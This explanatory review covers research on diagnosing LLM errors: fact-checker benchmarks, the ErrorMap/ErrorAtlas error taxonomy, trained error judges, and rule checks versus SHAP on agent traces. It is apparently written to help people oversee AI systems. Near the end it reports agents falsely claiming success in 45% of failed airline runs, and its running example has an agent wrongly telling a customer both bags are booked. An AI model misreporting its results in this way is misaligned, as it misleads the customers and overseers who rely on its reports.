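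LLM-AggreFact doesn't separate claims the source contradicts from claims missing from the source. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) labelled claims as supported, contradicted or missing from the source. They collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. One false claim was that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan. The table gives each checker's F1 score averaged over the three labels.

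| Evidence given with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| The deciding passage | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| A longer extract from the same page | 0.701 | 0.718 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 |

These two models scored lower mainly when they had to find the deciding passage within a page. Also having to choose among pages made little further difference to them, but it further lowered the scores of all four smaller open models in the study. An overseer can therefore expect better labels from a checker that receives short, relevant passages, and context attribution is one way to select them. But a passage that merely influenced the claim would be a poor choice, because a checker that saw only the K1 sheet might accept the three-year warranty.

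All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of them. Sonnet 5 labelled 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supplementary claims correctly. A customer who asks about the warranty will act on the direct answer, so the shop could have a person check that claim and leave the rest to the software. Checking every claim by hand is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators.

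The four open models also did much worse when they saw the question and the whole answer along with the claim. One of them labelled 93% of the claims as supported, up from 54%, despite an instruction to judge only the claim. It is safer to give such a checker each claim by itself, rewritten to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the K2 kettle".

Checkers can also confuse a relevant source with a supporting one. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and citations and scores relevance and support separately. In one example, an answer calls a Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the source is relevant but contradicts the claim. Six other language models supplied the reference labels, and they disagreed more often about relevance than about support,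 frequently in cases like this one. Because there were no human labels, the scores measure how well the eight models agree with other models, which may share their mistakes.

A correct label can also become outdated. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, for instance when a company changes its policy, so they recorded a date with every label.

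## Sorting the errors of 83 models into types

A support checker judges one claim at a time. An overseer with hundreds of wrong answers also needs to know which kinds of error are most common to decide what to fix first. Researchers at IBM Research, Stanford and MIT published a method for finding this out, ErrorMap, in January 2026. It uses a language model to label each wrong answer, then sorts the labels into types. The researchers applied it to 83 models and 35 datasets and called the resulting list of types ErrorAtlas.

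### One wrong answer and its label

ErrorMap starts from answers that a benchmark has marked as failures. For each one, an LLM judge receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers. The judge first lists what a correct answer needs. It then checks the wrong answer against each requirement and quotes the relevant passage. Finally, it identifies the first major error that led to the wrong result, summarises it and gives it a short label. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

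One mathematics problem asks for all positive integers a, b and c whose cubes add up to 2001. The only solution is 10, 10 and 1, which can be written in three orders. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite tried 12, 11 and 10 as the largest number, found the solution and wrote out all three orders, but its final answer contained only one of them. The judge checked six requirements:

| Requirement | Judge's rating |
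|---|---|
| Show that no number can be larger than 12 | Correct |
| Assume an order, to avoid duplicate work | Correct |
| Check every possible value of the largest number | Partially correct |
| Find the solution 10, 10 and 1 | Correct |
| List the solution in every order | Partially correct |
| State that there are no other solutions | Missing |

The judge labelled the error "Incomplete solution set". The model had stopped searching too early, but the cases it skipped contain no further solutions, and the answer failed because of its last line instead.

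The list of requirements lets the judge detect omissions, which are hard to find by highlighting words or scoring tokens. For example, a judge that has first written down "list the solution in every order" can detect that two of the orders are missing.

The judge can also misreport the evidence. In another published example, DeepSeek-V3 had to choose which later Soviet foreign policy decision a 1931 speech by Stalin best supported. It chose the launch of Sputnik instead of the creation of the Warsaw Pact. The judge wrote that the answer "never mentions the Warsaw Pact", but DeepSeek-V3 had discussed the pact and rejected it. The judge's label, a misreading of the historical context, may still be right. Anyone can spot the judge's mistake by reading the answer, but nobody will check thousands of records this way.

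### From labels to categories

A language model next reads the labels in batches of up to 500 and groups them into at most 25 categories. Each category must describe a single skill rather than a subject, so "Factual Error" is a better category than "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". The model revises the list as it reads more batches, reviews it, and then assigns each error to one category or to "Other". It can repeat the process within a category to create up to three layers. For example, one answer left out how John of Brienne became King of Jerusalem. This error is under "Missing Required Element", then "Missing Contextual Details", then "Background Context Omission".

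To build ErrorAtlas, the researchers sampled about 10% of the failures, or 7,049 wrong answers. The work took about 7,200 model calls and three hours. It produced 17 categories:

| Category | Share of errors | Datasets (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Required Element | 15.6% | 31 |
| Specification Misinterpretation | 11.5% | 27 |
| Logical Reasoning Error | 9.1% | 25 |
| Incorrect Identification | 9.0% | 21 |
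| Computation Error | 8.5% | 22 |
| Output Formatting Error | 7.7% | 23 |
| Irrelevant/Extraneous Content | 7.1% | 24 |
| Factual Error | 5.7% | 22 |
| Incomplete Reasoning | 5.0% | 17 |
| Counting/Enumeration Error | 4.7% | 11 |
| Answer Selection Error | 4.4% | 16 |
| Naming/Symbol Error | 3.2% | 18 |
| Tool/API Usage Error | 2.8% | 16 |
| Unit Conversion Error | 1.8% | 12 |
| Inappropriate Refusal | 1.4% | 8 |
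| False Positive Detection | 1.0% | 8 |
| Error Detection Failure | 0.7% | 6 |

The remaining 1% consists of "Other" and "Hard to Analyze".

The lower layers are less well organized. "Inappropriate Refusal" has a subcategory for failing to refuse a disallowed request, which needs the opposite fix. "Computation Error" includes omitted parameters, which most people would look for under "Missing Required Element". An overseer should read some of the errors in a category before acting on the number of errors in it.

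### Answers that leave something out

Missing elements were the largest category and affected 82 of the 83 models. The researchers say that omissions and misread questions get too little attention in research on language models. The two largest categories make up 27% of the errors, nearly five times the share of factual errors.

Checking each claim against its sources would miss many omissions. In one medical example, a user asked what Tasmar contains. GPT-4o correctly named the active ingredient, tolcapone, and explained how the drug works and why doctors monitor patients who take it. The reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients, such as lactose and talc. The judge labeled the error "Omission of Required Ingredient List". A patient with an allergy might need that list, but others might be satisfied with GPT-4o's answer.

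The size of this category therefore depends partly on how much the reference answers include and partly on what counts as a failure. On datasets with graded scores, the researchers counted answers that scored below about 70% of the maximum as wrong. They set the threshold high to avoid missing real errors, so the failures probably include some answers that are mostly right but incomplete.

The choice of datasets matters even more. Fourteen of the 35 datasets test calls to software tools and eight are medical. On three benchmarks of difficult questions (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH), missing elements made up only 8% of the errors, compared with 35% for logical reasoning and 22% for computation. The 15.6% is an average over this collection, and the share in an organization's own logs could be very different.

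The researchers also use these three benchmarks to argue that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure. About 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and involved problems such as arithmetic, counting or a missing element. However, arithmetic is arguably part of what a mathematics test should measure.

### Comparing models by their errors

An error profile shows how often a model makes each type of error. The researchers compared Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro on HELM Capabilities, a collection of five benchmarks, by sorting all the errors of both models into the ErrorAtlas categories. Pro's average score was 4.8% higher, and it made far fewer errors of computation and incomplete reasoning. A developer could check whether these were the intended improvements. A customer could pay for Pro if the work involves calculations and choose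 the cheaper Flash for ordinary writing.

The number of errors of one type can fall while their share of all errors rises. Suppose an old version of a model makes 100 errors, 20 of them in computation, and a new version makes 60, 15 of them in computation. The new version is better at computation, but the share of computation errors has risen from 20% to 25%. To see whether a problem is getting better, an overseer should compare the two versions' error counts on the same questions.

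The researchers also ran ErrorMap on MMLU-Pro without the ErrorAtlas list, and it created five categories of its own: logical reasoning errors, factual errors, mathematical errors, misread prompts and incomplete answers. They compared GPT-4o's profile with a manual analysis of 120 of its errors, reported in *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. In that analysis, people attributed 39% of the errors to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation, 4% to misunderstanding the question and 10% to other causes.

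The researchers report a similar distribution, except that two of ErrorMap's categories corresponded to one manual category and ErrorMap had no "other" category. This is encouraging but limited evidence. With only 120 errors, the 39% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Similar totals also don't show that people and the judge would label the same answer the same way.

With the general ErrorAtlas list, factual errors made up only 3% of the errors on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH combined. This is lower than the 35% for missing knowledge partly because of the other two benchmarks and the wider range of models. The list's categories are probably another reason, because a model that doesn't know a fact may also identify the wrong thing or reason badly, and ErrorAtlas has separate categories for both.

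### How reliable are the labels?

The researchers used another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check the judge's work. They gave it the judge's analysis and the same information the judge had received, and it accepted the analysis as correct in 91% of cases. In a second test, they gave it an error and two categories, the assigned one and another drawn at random, and asked which fit better. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

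Both tests are fairly easy to pass. The first didn't include deliberately wrong analyses, so it doesn't measure how often the checking model would accept a plausible mistake. In the second, the random alternative is often absurd, such as "Inappropriate Refusal" for an arithmetic error. A harder test would use the closest alternative, such as "Incomplete Reasoning" for an error labelled "Missing Required Element".

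To test whether the labels were robust, the researchers had the judge analyse the same errors again with two reworded prompts. On an automatic measure, the new labels were on average 53% similar to the original ones, but this measure can underrate labels that mean the same thing in different words. The researchers therefore read 100 examples. In 45, the labels expressed the same idea, and in another 30 they differed only in how specific they were. In the other 25, the labels described different errors. The researchers suggest that one mistake can often have several reasonable names. Even so, an overseer can't treat a single label as definitive.

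The researchers then rebuilt the whole list twice. With a larger sample, different examples and a reworded prompt, the new list matched the old one with 88% precision and recall. With a smaller sample and a smaller Qwen model, precision was 100%, but recall fell to 52%. The researchers matched the categories by hand, and some of the matches are generous, such as pairing "Naming/Symbol Error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error". The smaller run also produced no category for factual errors, so an overseer using its list would have no obvious category for a false statement.

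Coverage, the share of errors that fit the list, was 95.2%. Such high coverage is unsurprising, because the researchers built the list from a sample of the same kinds of errors and made its categories broad enough to fit almost any error.

### A judge trained on a fixed list

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers*, decided on the categories first. They drew six main categories and 15 subcategories from earlier research and from failures in real conversations. They call the task "error attribution", although it doesn't involve scoring tokens.

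They collected 21,702 answers, mostly in Chinese, and 8,026 of them contained errors. Three annotators labelled each answer, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement on the error category had a kappa of 0.83, far above the figures for detailed translation error labels. This is probably partly because most of the answers had no error, and because the annotators chose one category for a whole answer instead of marking individual words.

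Xu and colleagues used most of these labels to train a small Qwen model as a judge and kept 2,896 answers for testing. The judges received both the reference answer and the answer to grade.

| Judge | Detecting errors (F1) | Accuracy of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen model | 0.970 | 83.6% |
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | 0.885 | 72.4% |
| Same Qwen model before training | 0.613 | 44.1% |

A small model can therefore learn a fixed list of error types well enough to beat a much larger model from 2023. It had an advantage because the annotators who labeled its training data also labeled the test data. Newer models might do as well without such training. When Xu and colleagues left the error categories out of the training data, the model's precision in detecting errors fell from 0.985 to 0.348 because it flagged almost every answer.

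The trained judge's performance on each category depends on the examples available for it. Reasoning errors made up 60% of the faulty answers, while the safety category had only eight examples, too few to train the judge on that category or test it properly. Xu and colleagues also say that their list doesn't cover every type of error, and that the judge names only one error even when an answer contains several.

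The same error can also fall under different types in the two lists. One user asked for ten Chinese books and got four. Xu and colleagues class this as "Content Inconsistency", under instruction following, but in ErrorAtlas it would probably count as a missing element, so the shares from the two studies can't be compared without relabelling the answers.

### Whether a label explains why a model failed

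ErrorMap argues that benchmarks show when models fail but not why, and presents its method as a remedy. Xu and colleagues likewise describe their task as tracing errors to their root causes. In both cases the judge receives only text, so it can identify which requirement the answer missed, but its account of what in the model caused the miss is a guess.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, the task is to find the probability that a letter chosen at random from "polynomial" is "n". The word has ten letters and one "n", so the answer is 1/10. In one response, the model counted two "n"s and answered 1/5, which is a "Process Error". In another, it counted one "n" correctly but still answered 1/5, which is a "Result Error". The labels can distinguish these mistakes only because the model wrote out its steps. They don't explain why it miscounted in the first response or gave an answer that didn't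 match its count in the second.

ErrorMap instructs the judge to name a weakness in the model's thinking, such as failing to recognise a fact, rather than just state that the model chose the wrong option. This encourages the judge to infer more than the text supports. Given the kettle reply, the judge might write that the model confused the refund and exchange deadlines. The deletion scores support that guess, but the judge had no access to them.

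One of the published summaries gives a cause that can't be the whole explanation. A model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space. According to the judge, it answered 166 instead of 48 because it wrongly assumed that the planes were in general position, meaning that none were parallel or specially aligned. But nine planes in general position create 130 regions, so the model must have made at least one more mistake.

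Like the comma in the Japan itinerary, the incomplete answer about cubes could have several causes. The model may have taken "solve" to mean "find one solution", learned in training that a final answer is usually a single item, or lost track of what it had written. ErrorMap acknowledges that the output gives only a partial view of what happens inside the model.

They argue that developers and buyers can use the labels anyway. A developer who sees many computation errors can give the model a calculator, run the test again and count how many remain. Someone choosing a model for medical questions may only need to know which one invents fewer facts. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) offers some support. It sorts 304,865 errors made by 15 models and uses the patterns to warn models in the prompt about relevant mistakes. It reports that these warnings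 significantly improve the models' mathematical reasoning.

This is a good argument when a quick test can show whether the fix worked. It is weaker when each attempt takes a lot of time and compute, as with retraining, because a wrong guess about the cause could waste months. In that case, attribution or another study of the model's internals may be worth the effort.

In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) distinguish between individual errors, the categories people sort them into, the underlying ways a model fails, and the fixes. They treat the categories as a noisy stand-in for the underlying failures, partly because whoever makes the list decides how detailed it is. They cite a study in which two error types, AssertionError and NameError, covered 86% of failures on a programming benchmark. An AssertionError usually means only that the program failed a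 test, so this label can cover a large share of failures while giving little information about any of them.

A single fix can also reduce errors in several categories. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting a model run Python code can reduce errors in arithmetic, counting and unit conversion. An overseer may therefore need fewer fixes than there are categories. Even if each fix dealt with only one category, five fixes would address the five most common categories in ErrorAtlas, which cover 54% of the errors.

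### Keeping the list or making a new one

ErrorMap can make a new list of error categories for each dataset or assign errors to an existing list. A new list fits the dataset's errors. On MMLU-Pro, five categories were enough, and the general list's categories for tool use and refusals would have been of little use.

However, totals from different lists aren't comparable. Suppose the shop makes a list in March and finds 40 cases of "Missing Information". In September, a new list has 25 cases of "Missing Deadline" and 20 of "Missing Return Address". Omissions may have become more common, or the new list may include errors that the old one put under other types. If the shop reused the March list in September, it could see whether the count had risen or fallen from 40.

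The judge also has to stay the same for such a comparison, since a new judge might apply the same categories more strictly. An open model like gpt-oss-120b helps because the shop can keep an unchanged copy.

A fixed list of error types can hide a new kind of failure. If the assistant started inventing discount codes, a judge might put some of them under "Factual Error" and others under "Irrelevant/Extraneous Content". Both totals would rise slightly, and nobody would see that the errors were related. "Other" is meant for new failures, but it stays almost empty because the other categories are so broad. The shop could make a fresh list every few months to look for new types and add any that matter to the fixed list. If it has kept the old replies, it could then relabel the old errors so that the totals remain comparable.

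How often new types appear is uncertain. Arbuzov and colleagues explicitly assume that the number of known types grows with the logarithm of the number of errors examined. They estimate that finding five more types would take about 15 times as many errors, and finding ten more about 220 times as many. Nobody has yet tested this assumption by counting the types in samples of increasing size from one system. They base the estimate partly on ErrorAtlas's 17 categories, but that number is small partly because ErrorMap's instructions allowed no more than 25.

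They also argue that a system with fixed tasks, tools, documents and rules tends to repeat a limited set of errors. If so, a fixed list of error types would be safer for the shop than for a general comparison of models. It would make sense to look for new types after the shop changes the system, such as by adding a refund tool or revising its policy.

Even a fresh list can include only failures that somebody has already found, and ErrorMap gets its failures from existing benchmarks. *ProbeLLM*, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, generates new test questions to look for weaknesses and groups the failures it finds into types. It divides a limited number of tests between exploring new areas and searching more closely around known failures.

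## An airline booking agent examined with SHAP and with rule checks

An agent can fail even when each of its steps looks reasonable, so its errors can be harder to describe than those in a single answer. In February 2026, Chaduvula and colleagues, most of them at the Vector Institute in Toronto, published a study comparing the two kinds of explanation. They used SHAP to explain a classifier of job adverts, had a language model check agents' traces against six requirements, and then applied SHAP to the results of those checks. They conclude that checks on the trace can reliably diagnose an agent's failures and that attribution can't. Their evidence for the checks comes mainly from 50 airline runs, and they support their claim about attribution mostly by argument.

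### A classifier of job adverts

The first experiment used two simple classifiers that decide whether a job advert is for an IT post. One was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word or pair of words, and the other was a small neural network. The explanations looked sensible. For example, "software" pushed the prediction towards IT and "accounting" pushed it away.

Chaduvula and colleagues then altered the inputs slightly and measured how much the ranking of influential words changed. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for the logistic regression and 0.61 for the neural network. The abstract gives only the 0.86, although the neural network is closer to a language model.

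Stability is also a weak test of an explanation, because a method that ranked the words alphabetically would be almost perfectly stable and explain nothing. The experiment applies attribution to the kind of task attribution was designed for, but the classifiers make one decision at a time, so we can't tell from the result how well attribution would work on an agent.

### Six checks on a run

In an invented example, a customer asks an airline's agent to move her Friday flight to Sunday and keep her two checked bags. The agent finds a Sunday flight and changes the booking. The booking tool's output shows that the new booking includes one bag. The agent then tells the customer, "You're all set, and both bags are included."

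TAU-bench Airline tests agents on tasks like this one. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the airline's policy while it searches and changes a database of bookings. *TAU-bench* scores a run mainly by whether the database ends up in the right state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this criterion rigorous because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Chaduvula and colleagues used 50 airline tasks and an agent built on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They also used 33 tasks from AssistantBench, in which an agent built on GPT-4.1 searches the web for information.

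GPT-5 judged whether the agent had met or violated each of six requirements in each run. It could read the agent's actions, the tool results and the intermediate reasoning, but not whether the run had succeeded, so it couldn't flag violations just because a run had failed. The table shows how often it flagged a violation in the airline runs.

| Check | What the agent should do | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
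|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Act in line with the user's goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Error recovery | Notice failed steps and recover | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| State tracking | Keep a consistent picture of the situation | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Tool correctness | Call tools with valid inputs | 31.6% | 45.2% |
| Tool choice | Pick the best tool for each step | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Plan adherence | Keep to a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |

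The agent in the baggage example would probably get a flag for state tracking, because it kept assuming two bags after the tool had reported one. It might also get one for error recovery, since it didn't notice the problem. The checks overlap, so one mistake can set off several flags.

Inconsistent state tracking was the flag that best separated failed runs from successful ones. The judge flagged it 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The abstract says that inconsistent state tracking "reduces success probability by 49%", which is the relative fall from 73.5% to 37.5%. The absolute fall is 36 percentage points.

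"Reduces" is also too strong. If long or difficult tasks make the agent lose track and also make it fail for other reasons, better state tracking would recover only part of the 36 points. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the checks mainly support conclusions about correlation.

Error recovery did not distinguish the two groups, since the judge flagged it in about two thirds of the runs in each. An overseer who investigated every run with that flag would spend most of their time on successful runs.

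### What fifty runs can show

The percentages imply that the judge flagged state tracking in 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes. If the 16 flags were spread at random over the 50 runs, a difference at least this unlikely would occur about 2.7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). That is below the usual limit of 5%, but the study ran six checks, and the largest of six differences can easily look impressive by chance. A standard, cautious correction multiplies the 2.7% by six, which gives 16%. The 36-point fall in success rate is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 28 points.

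The paper's counts are also inconsistent. All the percentages in the table fit 19 failures and 31 successes, but the list of runs gives 22 failures and 28 successes. Suppose the list is right and the table counts three failures as successes. If none of the three had a state-tracking flag, the judge flagged 10 of 22 failures and 6 of 28 successes, a difference that would arise by chance about 13% of the time, even before the correction. If all three had the flag, the judge flagged 13 of 22 failures and 3 of 28 successes, and the result would be convincing even after the correction. Checking the outcomes of these three runs could therefore affect the conclusion more than the choice of statistical test.

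Taken at face value, the flag would be modestly useful for finding failures. An overseer who read the 16 flagged runs would find 10 of the 19 failures, compared with about six in 16 runs picked at random.

The web tasks support even weaker conclusions, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge flagged the choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. Chaduvula and colleagues call such violations "hard blockers", but even if the 15 flags were unrelated to success, there would be a 29% chance that neither successful run had one. The judge also flagged intent alignment in both successful runs, so the same reasoning would lead to the implausible conclusion that an agent must depart from the user's goal to succeed.

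### Doubts about outcomes and records

The study compares the flags with the benchmark's verdicts, some of which are wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. In one task, the agent should look up a ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse the refund. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

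Some of the recorded failures are doubtful too. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of agents on the same benchmark. They measured how often an agent solved a task in all five attempts, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated this rate by nearly 50% for leading agents. If such errors are unrelated to the judge's flags, they add noise to the comparison, and the real link between state tracking and failure could be stronger than the measured one.

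The traces may be a more serious concern, because they could include actions the agent never took. Chaduvula and colleagues collected them with the software behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL, 2025), which runs agents on several benchmarks and logs what they do. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined 2,334 airline records that HAL had published and found actions by the grading program in 68% of them. The grader works out the correct final state by carrying out the correct actions in the same simulated airline. The simulation adds these actions to the agent's list, and HAL then stores the whole list as the agent's own. In total, 58 records contained the complete correct sequence even though the agent had made no tool calls.

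Such a record could mislead a judge. In a failed run, the grader's correct booking change would follow the agent's wrong one, and the agent would seem to have lost track of what it had already done. In a successful run, the two changes would match. This could link state-tracking flags to failure even if the agent never lost track of anything. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Vector Institute study, but it would be worth checking before anyone relies on the result. HAL's raw logs allow a reader to separate the agent's tool calls from the grader's.

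Liu also found that the grader skipped about half of the runs by HAL's general-purpose agent, and that HAL recorded those runs as failures. This error matters less here because Chaduvula and colleagues used an agent written for the benchmark, and the grader had checked 98% of that agent's runs in Liu's sample.

### SHAP over the judge's flags

For the third experiment, Chaduvula and colleagues turned each airline run into six yes-or-no values, one per check. They trained a logistic regression to predict success from these values and used SHAP to explain its predictions.

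SHAP is simple for this kind of model. If the checks are treated as independent, the score of a check in one run is

score = weight × (flag − share of runs with the flag)

where the flag is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The judge flagged state tracking in 32% of the runs. If its weight were −1.2 (an invented figure), a run with the flag would get −1.2 × (1 − 0.32) = −0.82, which lowers the predicted log odds of success. A run without the flag would get +0.38.

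Chaduvula and colleagues ranked the checks by the average absolute value of their scores over all runs. Intent alignment came first, state tracking second and tool correctness third. This average combines how much a violation matters with how common it is. If state tracking, intent alignment (flagged in 50% of runs) and plan adherence (flagged in 16%) all had a weight of −1.2, their averages would be 0.52, 0.60 and 0.32. A rare violation can therefore rank low even if it does as much harm each time it occurs as a common one.

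Ignoring the signs is a bigger problem for tool correctness. Runs in which the judge found an incorrect tool call succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the other runs. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the flag picks up small slips that the agent recovers from, or that flagged agents were attempting more complex operations. The difference could also easily be due to chance. In any case, an overseer who saw only the ranking might spend weeks preventing tool errors that did little harm.

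According to the paper, violations of all three top checks tend to push the prediction towards failure. Yet runs that violated tool correctness succeeded more often than runs that didn't. Both can be true because the regression weighs the six flags together, and flags that often occur together can reverse the signs of one another's weights. But the data include only 19 failures, so the weights can't be very reliable.

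SHAP explains the regression in this experiment rather than the agent, much as the attributions in the translation studies explained the quality estimation model. The regression's inputs are the judge's flags. For the customer with two bags, SHAP could show that the state-tracking flag lowered the predicted chance of success, but it couldn't identify the sentence about the bags or correct an incorrect flag. SHAP can help an overseer see which checks are related to failure across many runs, but a table of success rates with and without each flag does much the same and is easier to read.

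### The case against attribution for agents

Chaduvula and colleagues have a good argument that attribution is badly suited to diagnosing agents. Attribution explains one output, but an agent produces dozens, and an early mistake can go unnoticed until much later. As with the benchmark errors, the overseer has to find the step that went wrong before using attribution.

Even at the right step, the SHAP scores may not reveal the error. For the claim that both bags were included, the highest score might go to the customer's request or to a note the agent wrote earlier, but both might have scored just as high if the claim had been true.

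Deletion tests are also harder to interpret. If the overseer deletes an early message, the agent might search for different flights and receive different results. Keeping the rest of the trace unchanged tests a history that the agent would never have produced. Rerunning the agent from that point requires a copy of the booking database as it was then, and many repetitions because the agent's choices vary. If the agent failed because it never looked up the baggage rules, the trace contains no baggage rules to delete.

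But Chaduvula and colleagues never ran SHAP or any other attribution method on the text the agent had read, so the study contains no failed attempt to diagnose an agent this way. The project page says that attribution methods "fail to diagnose" such failures, which sounds like an experimental result. The wording in the paper's abstract, that they "cannot be applied reliably", is a little more careful. The researchers also accept that scores for a single step can be informative if the overseer knows what else the agent could have done and what information it had, and has a way to combine the scores into an account of the whole run.

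Token attribution can still help explain an agent's failure once somebody has found the wrong token, as Tan and colleagues showed for a minority of the failures on GAIA2. Instead of scoring individual tokens, *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides a run into components, such as user messages, tool results and reasoning steps, and scores their influence on a chosen action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides a benchmark with annotated components for testing whether such methods pick out the right ones. In the baggage example, a very low score for the tool's reply would suggest that the agent had hardly used it. The airline could then make the tool return a clear warning when the number of bags changes. The judge's flag would not point to this fix, because an agent that misread the reply would get the same flag as one that ignored it.

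*AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates Shapley values for an agent's tools. It would probably give a high score to the airline's tool for changing bookings, which is unsurprising and doesn't explain the false sentence. *SkillShapley* (2026) scores the steps of a written procedure that an agent follows. These scores are easier for an overseer to act on, since the airline can rewrite or remove a step. The drawback is that every combination of steps needs a fresh run of the agent, although the method saves earlier results to reduce the number of runs.

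The argument against attribution is therefore strongest for finding and describing an error in a run, and much weaker for working out why the agent made it. *From Models to Systems*, a survey of research on explaining agents, says explanations should do both, covering which tools a system uses and how, as well as how execution traces causally influence its behaviour. Checks on a trace can't establish that causal influence on their own.

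### A packet of explanation, evidence and verification

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that every explanation should come with the material needed to check it. They call the bundle a Minimal Explanation Packet. It has three parts, and a packet for the baggage error might contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The agent said both bags were included after the tool had reported one. |
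| Evidence and context | The customer's request, the inputs and result of the booking change, and the agent's final message |
| Verification | The judge's flag for state tracking, and a repeat of the run from the booking change onwards |

The same format works for attribution. For a job advert, the explanation would be the SHAP scores, the evidence would be the advert and the prediction, and the verification would be a test of whether the ranking stays stable when the text changes slightly. An overseer could then store both kinds of explanation in the same format.

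The paper's packet counts the judge's flags as verification, but in the airline study those flags are also the diagnosis, so they can't independently confirm it. Judges also make many mistakes when they label traces. A check by a second reader, or by a simple program that compares the number of bags in the tool's reply with the number in the agent's message, would be better evidence. Repeating the run can show whether the error is likely to recur, but a correct second run wouldn't mean that the explanation of the first error was wrong.

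The evidence can also be incomplete. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions may be spread over the benchmark, the software around the model and the model provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. They recommend also logging what the grader received, its criteria and its decision. Liu recommends recording the origin of every action, which would have prevented the confusion between the agent and the grader.

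A packet should also state the rule that the agent broke. The label "state tracking" is too general, because it covers a wrong bag count, a wrong date and a forgotten passenger. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts checkable rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions and checks traces against them. In one type of violation, an agent skipped a calculator tool that it was required to use. On traces from τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, AgentPex's findings correlated with failure, and it also found violations in how agents worked that checking only the final outcome missed. "Skipped the required calculator" would be more useful to an airline than a flag for tool choice, because the airline could go straight to the instruction and enforce it.

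Chaduvula and colleagues organised their experiments around the parts of the packet, but they didn't test whether packets help anyone find or fix errors.

### Explaining a run to the person who asked for it

The customer in the example has only the agent's word that both bags are included, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) suggests that she shouldn't trust it. The paper examined 1,797 airline runs on τ²-bench by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models succeeded in 78% of the runs, but they falsely claimed success in 45% of the 393 failures. That share was 47% for retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, so a pattern found in one kind of work may not hold in another.

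*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to explain an agent's run to users without relying on the agent's own account. A language model first divides the user's goal into requirements, such as "The new flight is on Sunday" and "The booking includes two bags." At each step, it proposes which requirements the agent treats as met and which ones the trace supports, and gives the location of the evidence. An ordinary program discards proposals that point to missing or unsuitable evidence and labels any mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the evidence. The language model then writes an explanation from the resulting report, without rereading the raw trace.

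The program distinguishes external evidence, such as a tool result, from the agent's own statements. If the agent acts as if two bags are included and neither source supports this, the requirement is "Ungrounded". If a tool result shows that a requirement is met but the agent acts as if it weren't, the label is "Missed External Evidence".

The labels can miss problems like the baggage error because they treat evidence for a requirement as either present or absent. A tool result that contradicts the requirement therefore counts the same as no tool result. If the agent had written in its notes that both bags were included, the program could label the requirement "Self Grounded". Vineis and colleagues count that label as agreement between behaviour and evidence, so the explanation might never mention the lost bag.

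They tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions that required searching or calculation. For 32 of the traces, a person built the same kind of report by hand. On average, the method's reports matched 82% of the entries in the handmade ones, while a language model that filled in the whole report in one attempt matched 6%. An entry with any wrong detail counted as an error. Both approaches used a small, cheap Gemini model, so the gap partly reflects how hard it is for such a model to complete a long form at once.

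The comparison of the written explanations is more useful, because the alternative was to ask the same model directly to explain the trace. People gave 97% of the new method's explanations a positive overall rating, compared with 31% of the direct ones. They rejected 46% of the direct explanations outright as unfaithful to the trace. The direct method also produced no explanation for 18% of the 548 traces, mostly long ones that could exceed the model's input limit.

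On 23 direct explanations that both people and an LLM judge rated, people approved of 22% overall and the judge approved of 83%. A company that used such a judge to test its explanations might release many that read well but misdescribe what the agent did.

These results come from only 12 questions, and the ratings don't measure whether users make better decisions. The method also doesn't check whether the agent's final answer is correct, so a customer could receive an accurate account of a run without learning that the outcome was wrong.

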